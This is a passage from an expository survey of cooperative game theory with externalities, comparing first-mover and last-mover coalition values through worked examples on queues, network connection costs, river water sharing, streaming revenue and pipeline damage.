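S gets its last-mover value if it pays the highest price it would be willing to pay. If it pays the lowest price the outsiders would accept, it gets v(N) − v_F(N\S), its value in the dual of the first-mover game. A price in between gives S a weighted average of the two values, with weights that depend on how well each side bargains.

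The negotiation leads to a weighted average of the last-mover values and the *dual* of the first-mover values, although Atay and Trudeau describe it as a weighted average of the last-mover and first-mover values. The difference affects the core. Growers 1 and 2 have a last-mover value of 9, a first-mover value of 14 and a dual value of 15 − 4 = 11. With equal weights, their claim is 10 using the dual and 11.5 using the first-mover value.

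The dual values are never below the last-mover values, so the core of the negotiated average contains the anti-core of the first-mover game and is contained in the core of the last-mover game. Under a negative externality, this core is therefore never empty. A direct average can have an empty core, as it does in the growers' example when the first-mover values have more than half the weight. With equal weights, its core contains only one division of the growers' 15, into 6.5, 5 and 3.5.

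The two averages are equivalent for the Shapley value because a game and its dual have the same Shapley value. With equal weights, both give the growers 6.25, 5 and 3.75.

The negotiation makes sense only if the outsiders can easily undo their choice. For example, a player can give up a slot in a queue, but an airline cannot recover the cost of a runway it has already built. If the choice is hard to undo, S has less to offer, and its value should be closer to the last-mover value.

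### The objection that ceilings are unfair

A first-mover ceiling limits a player to what it could earn by using the shared resource itself. This can deny a fair reward to a player who gives up some of the resource to someone who can use it better. Critics have raised this objection about rivers, where the ceiling would limit an upstream country to the benefit of consuming all the water that reaches it.

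In the tank example, grower 3 draws two units and earns 4 if it goes first. In the joint plan, it gives its second unit to grower 1, who earns 3 from it. That unit would be worth 1 on grower 3's field, so the transfer creates a gain of 2. Grower 3 earns 3 from the unit it keeps, so with a ceiling of 4 it can be paid at most 1. That only covers its loss, so the entire gain has to go to the other growers.

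Whether this is unfair depends on whether grower 3 had a right to the water. If it owned two of the four units, it would be selling one of them and could reasonably expect a share of the gain. If nobody owned the water, going first would already be a privilege, and a payment equal to the value of that privilege would be generous.

Atay and Trudeau point out that a group that accepts the objection can drop the ceilings and keep the floors, since the core of the last-mover game contains stable divisions that give more compensation. In the tank example, these divisions can give grower 3 up to 6. But the floors alone also allow a division that gives grower 3 nothing, whereas the ceilings guarantee it at least 1, because growers 1 and 2 can get at most 14 of the 15.

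## Worked cases: queues, shared networks and rivers

Researchers who study queues, networks and rivers have each made their own assumptions about how outsiders act, often without a common theory. Small examples from the three subjects show how much these assumptions change the amounts of money involved.

### A queue for one machine

Three players each have one job for a machine that runs one job per period. The cost per period until a job is finished is 3 for player 1, 2 for player 2 and 1 for player 3. The order 1, 2, 3 minimizes the total cost, which is 3 + 4 + 3 = 10, so v(N) = −10.

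Maniquet (2003), in *A characterization of the Shapley value in queueing problems*, values a coalition as if its jobs run before everyone else's. Chun (2006), in *A pessimistic approach to the queueing problem*, values it as if its jobs run after the outsiders'. For example, if players 1 and 2 go after a single outsider, they get periods 2 and 3. If their costs per period are 3 and 2, they lose 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12.

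| Coalition | Value if it goes first | Value if it goes last |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | −3 | −9 |
| {2} | −2 | −6 |
| {3} | −1 | −3 |
| {1, 2} | −7 | −12 |
| {1, 3} | −5 | −9 |
| {2, 3} | −4 | −7 |
| {1, 2, 3} | −10 | −10 |

Player 3, which has the least urgent job, has a Shapley value of −2 in Maniquet's game and −0.5 in Chun's. In Maniquet's game it adds −1 if it joins the coalition first, −2 if it joins second and −3 if it joins last. In Chun's game it adds −3 if it joins first, 0 if it joins player 1 alone and −1 if it joins player 2 alone. If it joins last, it adds +2, because players 1 and 2 each move up one period and together save 5, while player 3 loses only 3 by taking the last period.

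In both cases the jobs run in the cheapest order, and payments between the players make up the difference:

| Player | Own waiting cost | Payoff, first-mover game | Payment | Payoff, last-mover game | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −4.5 | Pays 1.5 | −6 | Pays 3 |
| 2 | 4 | −3.5 | Receives 0.5 | −3.5 | Receives 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | Receives 1 | −0.5 | Receives 2.5 |

*On the Coincidence of the Shapley Value and the Nucleolus* (Chun and Hokari, 2007) gives simple formulas for the payments between players in a queue. Under the minimal transfer rule, which comes from Maniquet's game, each player pays everyone behind them half of the recipient's waiting cost per period. The maximal transfer rule, which comes from Chun's game, uses the payer's waiting cost instead.

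To see where the halves come from, suppose players 1 and 3 toss a coin for the earlier of two adjacent periods. If player 1 wins, it keeps the period and pays nothing. If player 3 wins, it can sell the period to player 1 at any price between 1 and 3, because player 3 would lose 1 by waiting longer and player 1 would save 3. On average, player 1 pays 0.5 if the price is 1, as under the minimal rule, and 1.5 if the price is 3, as under the maximal rule. So the two assumptions about outsiders differ only in who gets the gain when an urgent job overtakes a less urgent one.

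The maximal rule breaks the ceiling that no player should do better than if nobody else wanted the machine. Player 3 gets −0.5, but would get −1 if it went first with no one else in the queue. If its waiting cost were 0, it would receive (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 just for joining, so a group that uses this rule should expect people with no urgent job to turn up for the money. The minimal rule would pay nothing to a player with no waiting cost, but it gives the whole gain from each swap to the player with the more urgent job. Critics raise this objection to ceilings in general.

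Chun's game is convex and Maniquet's is concave. Atay and Trudeau point out that both divisions therefore give every coalition at least its last-mover value, and that the division from Maniquet's game also gives no coalition more than its ceiling.

Chun and Hokari also show that the nucleolus gives the same division as the Shapley value in each game. Under the minimal rule, every coalition is as far below its ceiling as its outsiders are below theirs. The gap is 1 for player 3 and for players 1 and 2 together, and 1.5 for player 1 and for players 2 and 3 together. The choice between the Shapley value and the nucleolus therefore makes no difference here, but the group still has to decide whether a coalition or its outsiders are served first.

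A queue's cost is a sum over pairs of players. When two players share a machine, the cheapest arrangement makes the one with the lower waiting cost wait one extra period. Maniquet's value for a coalition is therefore its members' own waiting costs for one period each, plus the lower waiting cost in every pair of members. With twenty players, the modeller needs only 190 pairs of waiting costs instead of the values of 1,048,575 coalitions.

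#### When the players can buy machines

In *Queueing games with an endogenous number of machines* (2024), Atay and Trudeau let each coalition buy as many machines as it wants, which makes the externality positive. A coalition should then pay at most its first-mover cost, which is what it pays if it uses only its own machines.

Suppose a machine costs 3 and the waiting costs are still 3, 2 and 1. Alone, players 1, 2 and 3 would pay 6, 5 and 4. Players 1 and 2 would share a machine and pay 3 + 3 + 4 = 10, players 1 and 3 would pay 8, and players 2 and 3 would pay 7. All three together would pay 13, whether they buy one machine or two.

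If players 2 and 3 will pay no more than 7, player 1 has to pay at least 6. By the same reasoning, player 2 has to pay at least 5 and player 3 at least 3. These amounts add up to 14, but the total cost is 13, so some pair has a reason to leave however the cost is divided. The three players do no better together than if players 2 and 3 shared one machine and player 1 bought another.

Stable divisions exist at some other prices. At a price of 2, the group buys two machines, and the only stable division charges the players 5, 4 and 2. At a price of 5, it buys one machine for a total cost of 15. Every stable division charges the players at least 6, 5 and 3, and they can split the remaining 1 in any way. Atay and Trudeau's theorems imply that no stable division exists for any price strictly between 2 and 4.

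With more players, stability can come and go several times as the price rises. For five players with waiting costs of 20, 20, 15, 10 and 5, they find:

| Price of a machine | Is any division stable? |
|---|---|
| Up to 15 | Yes |
| Above 15 and below 25 | No |
| 25 to 40 | Yes |
| Above 40 and below 100 | No |
| 100 or more | Yes |

A modeller who finds stable divisions at two prices therefore can't assume that they exist at the prices in between.

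Who may use a newly bought machine also matters. Atay and Trudeau's 2022 preprint of the same work describes five players already queued for one machine, with waiting costs of 20, 15, 13, 13 and 5 from first to last. A second machine costs 18. Buying it would save the group 46 after its price is deducted, but would save player 1 nothing because player 1 is already first.

Suppose a coalition has sole use of a machine it buys, and its members may overtake outsiders as long as no outsider waits longer than before. The four groups of three among players 2 to 5 can then save 36, 25, 44 and 38, or 143 in total. Each of these players belongs to three of the groups, so a stable division would have to give the four players together at least 143/3 ≈ 47.7, which is more than the 46 available.

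If the whole queue moves up when someone buys a machine, the same four groups save only 36, 20, 31 and 33. These savings total 120, which requires a payout of only 40. Atay and Trudeau prove that stable divisions always exist with such public machines if the initial queue puts the players with the highest waiting costs first. Sharing the machine makes the agreement more stable because a group that leaves cannot keep the benefit of its purchase to itself.

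### Connecting to a shared source

Two households need a connection to a power station, the source. A direct link costs 2 for household 1 and 6 for household 2, and a link between the households costs 3. The cheapest network connects household 1 directly and household 2 through household 1, for a total of 5.

Most researchers have assumed that a coalition connects first and cannot use the outsiders' locations. Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga (2006), in *The optimistic TU game in minimum cost spanning tree problems*, assume instead that the outsiders are already connected and that the coalition can connect through them for free.

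| Coalition | Cost if it connects first | Cost if it connects last |
|---|---|---|
| {1} | 2 | 2 |
| {2} | 6 | 3 |
| {1, 2} | 5 | 5 |

The externality is positive, so a coalition should pay at most the cost of connecting first and at least the cost of connecting last. Under the upper limits alone, household 1 can pay anything from −1 to 2, and household 2 pays the rest, from 3 to 6. A payment of −1 means that household 1 connects for free and receives 1 from household 2. The lower limits require households 1 and 2 to pay at least 2 and 3, respectively. Those add up to the full cost, so (2, 3) is the only division left.

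Charles Bird proposed this division in 1976. It follows Prim's algorithm, which builds the network from the source by repeatedly adding the cheapest link from a connected location to an unconnected one. Each household pays for the link that connects it. Here household 1 joins first and pays 2, and household 2 then joins through household 1 and pays 3.

The general existence theorem for ceilings covers only negative externalities, but a direct argument works for networks. Suppose a coalition connects last, after all the outsiders. Each member can build the link it pays for under Bird's rule. That link leads to the source, to an outsider who is already connected, or to another member who is building a link towards the source. The coalition therefore never needs to spend more than its members' Bird payments, so these payments meet every lower limit on costs. The argument works because households,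 unlike the buyers with falling costs, want a connection whatever it costs.

#### Which costs should count

A second way to reach the same set of divisions is to reduce the costs that the network does not use. For every pair of locations, the modeller finds the path between them in the cheapest network and replaces the cost of a direct link with the cost of the most expensive link on that path. The path from the source to household 2 has links of 2 and 3, so the direct link falls from 6 to 3. The resulting list is the irreducible cost matrix:

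| Link | Original cost | Irreducible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source to household 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Source to household 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Household 1 to household 2 | 3 | 3 |

With these costs, household 2 would pay 3 even if it connected first, so the only stable division is again (2, 3). Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga prove that the reduction never changes the connect-last costs and makes the two games dual. Atay and Trudeau conclude that a modeller can find the stable divisions under irreducible costs without doing the reduction, by applying the connect-last limits to the original costs.

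The Shapley value depends on whether coalitions connect first or last. If they connect first, household 1 pays (2 + 5 − 6)/2 = 0.5 and household 2 pays (6 + 5 − 2)/2 = 4.5, a division that Anirban Kar studied in 2002. If they connect last, the households pay 2 and 3. Researchers call the connect-last Shapley value the folk rule.

Bergantiños and Vidal-Puga give a more striking example, in which a direct link costs 10 for household 1 and 100 for household 2, and a link between the households costs 2. The connect-first Shapley value makes household 2 pay 51 and gives household 1 a payment of 39, while the folk rule charges each household 6. They strongly prefer the folk rule. They argue that the connect-first calculation is too pessimistic because it leaves household 1 unconnected, though household 1 also wants power. That seems right as a forecast, since household 2 would face the full cost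 of 100 only if household 1 went without power or refused to let it connect.

But if household 1 does have the right to refuse, household 2 depends on it, and the folk rule gives household 1 no reward for that. The rule also ignores much of the information about costs. In this example it charges each household 6 whether the direct link to household 2 costs 10 or 100. *Cost Sharing under Private Valuation and Connection Control* (2023) reports this objection and describes Trudeau's compromise, the cycle-complete solution, which changes the original costs less than the folk rule does.

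The rules also respond differently to price changes. If the cost of the link between the households in the original example rises from 3 to 4, the total rises from 5 to 6. Kar's rule charges each household 0.5 more. The folk rule leaves household 1's bill at 2 and charges household 2 the whole increase.

Another weakness of Bird's rule is that a household may be able to lower its bill by blocking a link. Suppose direct links to the source cost 3 for household 1 and 4 for household 2, and the link between them costs 2. Under Bird's rule, household 1 pays 3 and household 2 pays 2. If household 1 refuses a direct link, household 2 has to connect first for 4, and household 1 then pays only 2. The refusal saves household 1 1, but it raises household 2's bill by 2 and the cost of the network from 5 to 6. Under the folk rule, household 1 would have no reason to block the link, because doing so would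 raise its bill from 2.5 to 3.

### Sharing a river

Two countries share a river. Two units of water enter in country 1, which is upstream, and none in country 2, which is downstream. A country that consumes x units gains √x. Each additional unit is worth less than the one before, so the total gain is largest when each country consumes one unit, and v(N) = 1 + 1 = 2.

If country 1 goes first, it consumes both units and gains √2 ≈ 1.41. If country 2 goes first, it also claims both units, which assumes that country 1 lets them pass. A country that goes last gets nothing, because the other country has used or claimed all the water.

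International lawyers have argued over whether a downstream country has a claim to water from upstream. Under *unlimited territorial integrity*, a country may use all the water that would naturally flow through its territory, and upstream countries have to let it pass. The first-mover values correspond to this doctrine. Under *absolute territorial sovereignty*, also called the Harmon doctrine, a country may use all the water on its own territory, regardless of the effect on countries downstream. Ambec and Sprumont used both doctrines in 2002 to define the values of coalitions.

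| Coalition | Goes first (territorial integrity) | Territorial sovereignty | Goes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| {2} | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 2 | 2 | 2 |

*A Bilateral River Bargaining Problem with Negative Externality* (2019) describes a version of territorial integrity that also entitles the downstream country to clean water. An upstream factory that pollutes the river lowers the value of each unit of water downstream, which is a direct externality. These coalition values don't include such damage, so the modeller has to choose a rule for who pays for it before using them.

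#### Three ways to divide the gain

If each country consumes one unit and no money changes hands, each gains 1. This division, used in the existence proof for negative externalities, satisfies every first-mover ceiling and last-mover floor. But under territorial sovereignty, country 1 would object because it could gain 1.41 by keeping its water.

Ambec and Sprumont propose the downstream incremental division, which gives each country the value it adds when the countries join in order from the source to the mouth. Country 1 gets 1.41 and country 2 gets 2 − 1.41 = 0.59. Country 2 therefore pays 0.41 for the unit of water it receives.

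The Shapley value is (1, 1) for both the first-mover and last-mover games. With the sovereignty values, country 1 gets (1.41 + 2)/2 ≈ 1.71 and country 2 gets 0.29.

| Division | Payoffs | Payment by country 2 | Meets the last-mover floors | Meets the sovereignty floors | Respects the first-mover ceilings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer | 1, 1 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Downstream incremental | 1.41, 0.59 | 0.41 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
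| Shapley value under sovereignty | 1.71, 0.29 | 0.71 | Yes | Yes | No |

Ambec and Sprumont proved that the downstream incremental division is always the only one that satisfies both the sovereignty floors and the first-mover ceilings. The proof that no other division can satisfy them is short. The countries from the source down to any point on the river have no outsiders upstream, so they control the same water and have the same value under either doctrine. Their floor therefore equals their ceiling, which fixes their total payment. Subtracting the total for the countries above a given country from the total that includes it leaves exactly what that country adds. It is harder to show that this division also satisfies the limits for all the other coalitions.

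When three countries share a river and three units of water enter at the top, the best plan gives each country one unit, for a total value of 3. The downstream incremental division gives countries 1, 2 and 3 about 1.73, 0.72 and 0.55. Under sovereignty, countries 1 and 3 are together worth only 1.73, the same as country 1 alone, because country 2 would consume any water that country 1 released for country 3. If the outsiders go last instead, countries 1 and 3 can claim the water and pass it through, so together they are worth 2√1.5 ≈ 2.45.

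#### Is the ceiling fair to the upstream country?

Jean-Jacques Herings and colleagues and René van den Brink and colleagues objected in 2007 that the ceilings are unfair to upstream countries. In the two-country example, sharing raises the total from 1.41 to 2, and the ceilings give country 2 the entire 0.59 increase.

Atay and Trudeau propose dropping the ceilings and keeping the last-mover floors. This gives country 1 little protection here, because both floors are 0 and country 2 could get everything. They also suggest the sovereignty values as a compromise, since these lie between the last-mover and first-mover values. The sovereignty values guarantee country 1 at least 1.41 and allow it up to 2, but they do this by giving it ownership of the water. Whether country 1 should own the water is a legal judgement that cannot be calculated from the countries' options.

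The no-transfer division is much easier to calculate than the others because it requires only the best joint plan. Atay and Trudeau recommend it when the alternatives are too hard to determine. Its drawback is that the upstream country gives up water without compensation.

#### Dividing the water itself

Some recent work divides the water instead of the gains from using it. *Fair allocation of riparian water rights* (2024) matches each doctrine to a rule and applies the rules to the Nile. In that paper, "no transfer" means that water stays where it enters the river, so country 1 keeps both units and country 2 gets none. In Atay and Trudeau's division, it means that water moves but money does not.

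The 2024 work also covers a third doctrine, *territorial integration of all basin states*, under which every country has an equal right to use the river, however much water it contributes. One rule based on this doctrine divides each inflow equally among the country where it enters and all the countries downstream, so each country gets one unit in this example.

*The geometric adjudication of water rights in international rivers* (2026) formalises a compromise that it links to Principle 2 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which balances a state's right to use its resources against its duty not to harm others. Country 1 keeps a fixed share γ of its inflow and passes on the rest. Each country downstream divides the water that reaches it in a similar way, until the last country takes what remains. If γ = 1, no water moves between countries, and if γ = 0, all the water goes to the last country. In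 the two-country example, γ = 1/2 gives each country one unit.

Rules based only on amounts of water can miss gains that depend on how the water is used. Suppose country 2 gains 2√x instead of √x. The best plan then gives 0.4 units to country 1 and 1.6 to country 2, for a total gain of about 3.16, while equal division yields 3. Countries that can trade water for money could start from the equal division and share the additional 0.16.

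#### Users who have had enough

The last-mover values above are simple because each country always wants more water, so outsiders that move first leave none. In 2008, Ambec and Lars Ehlers studied rivers whose users can be satiated, gaining nothing from water beyond some amount.

Suppose country 1 has no use for more than half a unit of water. If it takes only half a unit, country 2 gains √1.5 ≈ 1.22 by going last, which is its maximum last-mover value. But if country 1 loses nothing by taking extra water, it may take both units, just as grower 3 may empty the tank, so country 2's minimum last-mover value is 0. A modeller who uses the minimum lets country 1 demand payment for water it has no use for.

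Satiation also lets coalitions gain from cooperating when their members are not neighbours. In the three-country example, suppose country 2 wants only half a unit. Country 1 can then release 1.75 units, of which country 2 takes 0.5 and country 3 receives 1.25. Countries 1 and 3 each consume 1.25 and gain about 2.24 together, compared with 1.73 when country 2 could use everything that reached it. Because this value depends on how much country 2 takes, the modeller has to specify how outsiders behave even under territorial sovereignty.

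### Streaming revenue and pipelines

Researchers have recently applied the same approach to music streaming. Suppose two subscribers each pay 10. One plays artist A 90 times and artist B 10 times, and the other plays only artist B, 20 times. An optimistic value credits a group of artists with every subscription from someone who played any of them, and a pessimistic value credits it only with subscriptions from people who played nobody else:

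| Artists | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 |
| A and B | 20 | 20 |

The two games are dual, as Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero showed in 2025, because a group's optimistic value is the total revenue minus the pessimistic value of everyone else. In both games the Shapley value gives 5 to A and 15 to B, since it divides each subscription equally among the artists that the subscriber played. Dividing the 20 in proportion to plays would give 15 to A and 5 to B, which is less than the 10 paid by the subscriber who played only B.

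In Trudeau and Rosenthal's 2025 work, flow through a pipeline causes damage. Suppose user 1 is at the end of the pipeline's first section and user 2 is at the end of the second. Each needs one unit, and the damage in each section is the square of the flow through it. Two units pass through the first section, causing damage of 4, and one unit passes through the second, causing damage of 1.

If user 1 goes first and each user pays for the damage it adds, user 1 pays 1, and user 2 pays 3 for the first section and 1 for the second. If user 2 goes first, it pays 2 and user 1 pays 3. Averaged over the two orders, user 1 pays 2 and user 2 pays 3, the same as if the users whose flow passes through each section split its damage equally. The order changes how much each user pays but not the total, as with buyers who need fixed amounts from a shared plant.
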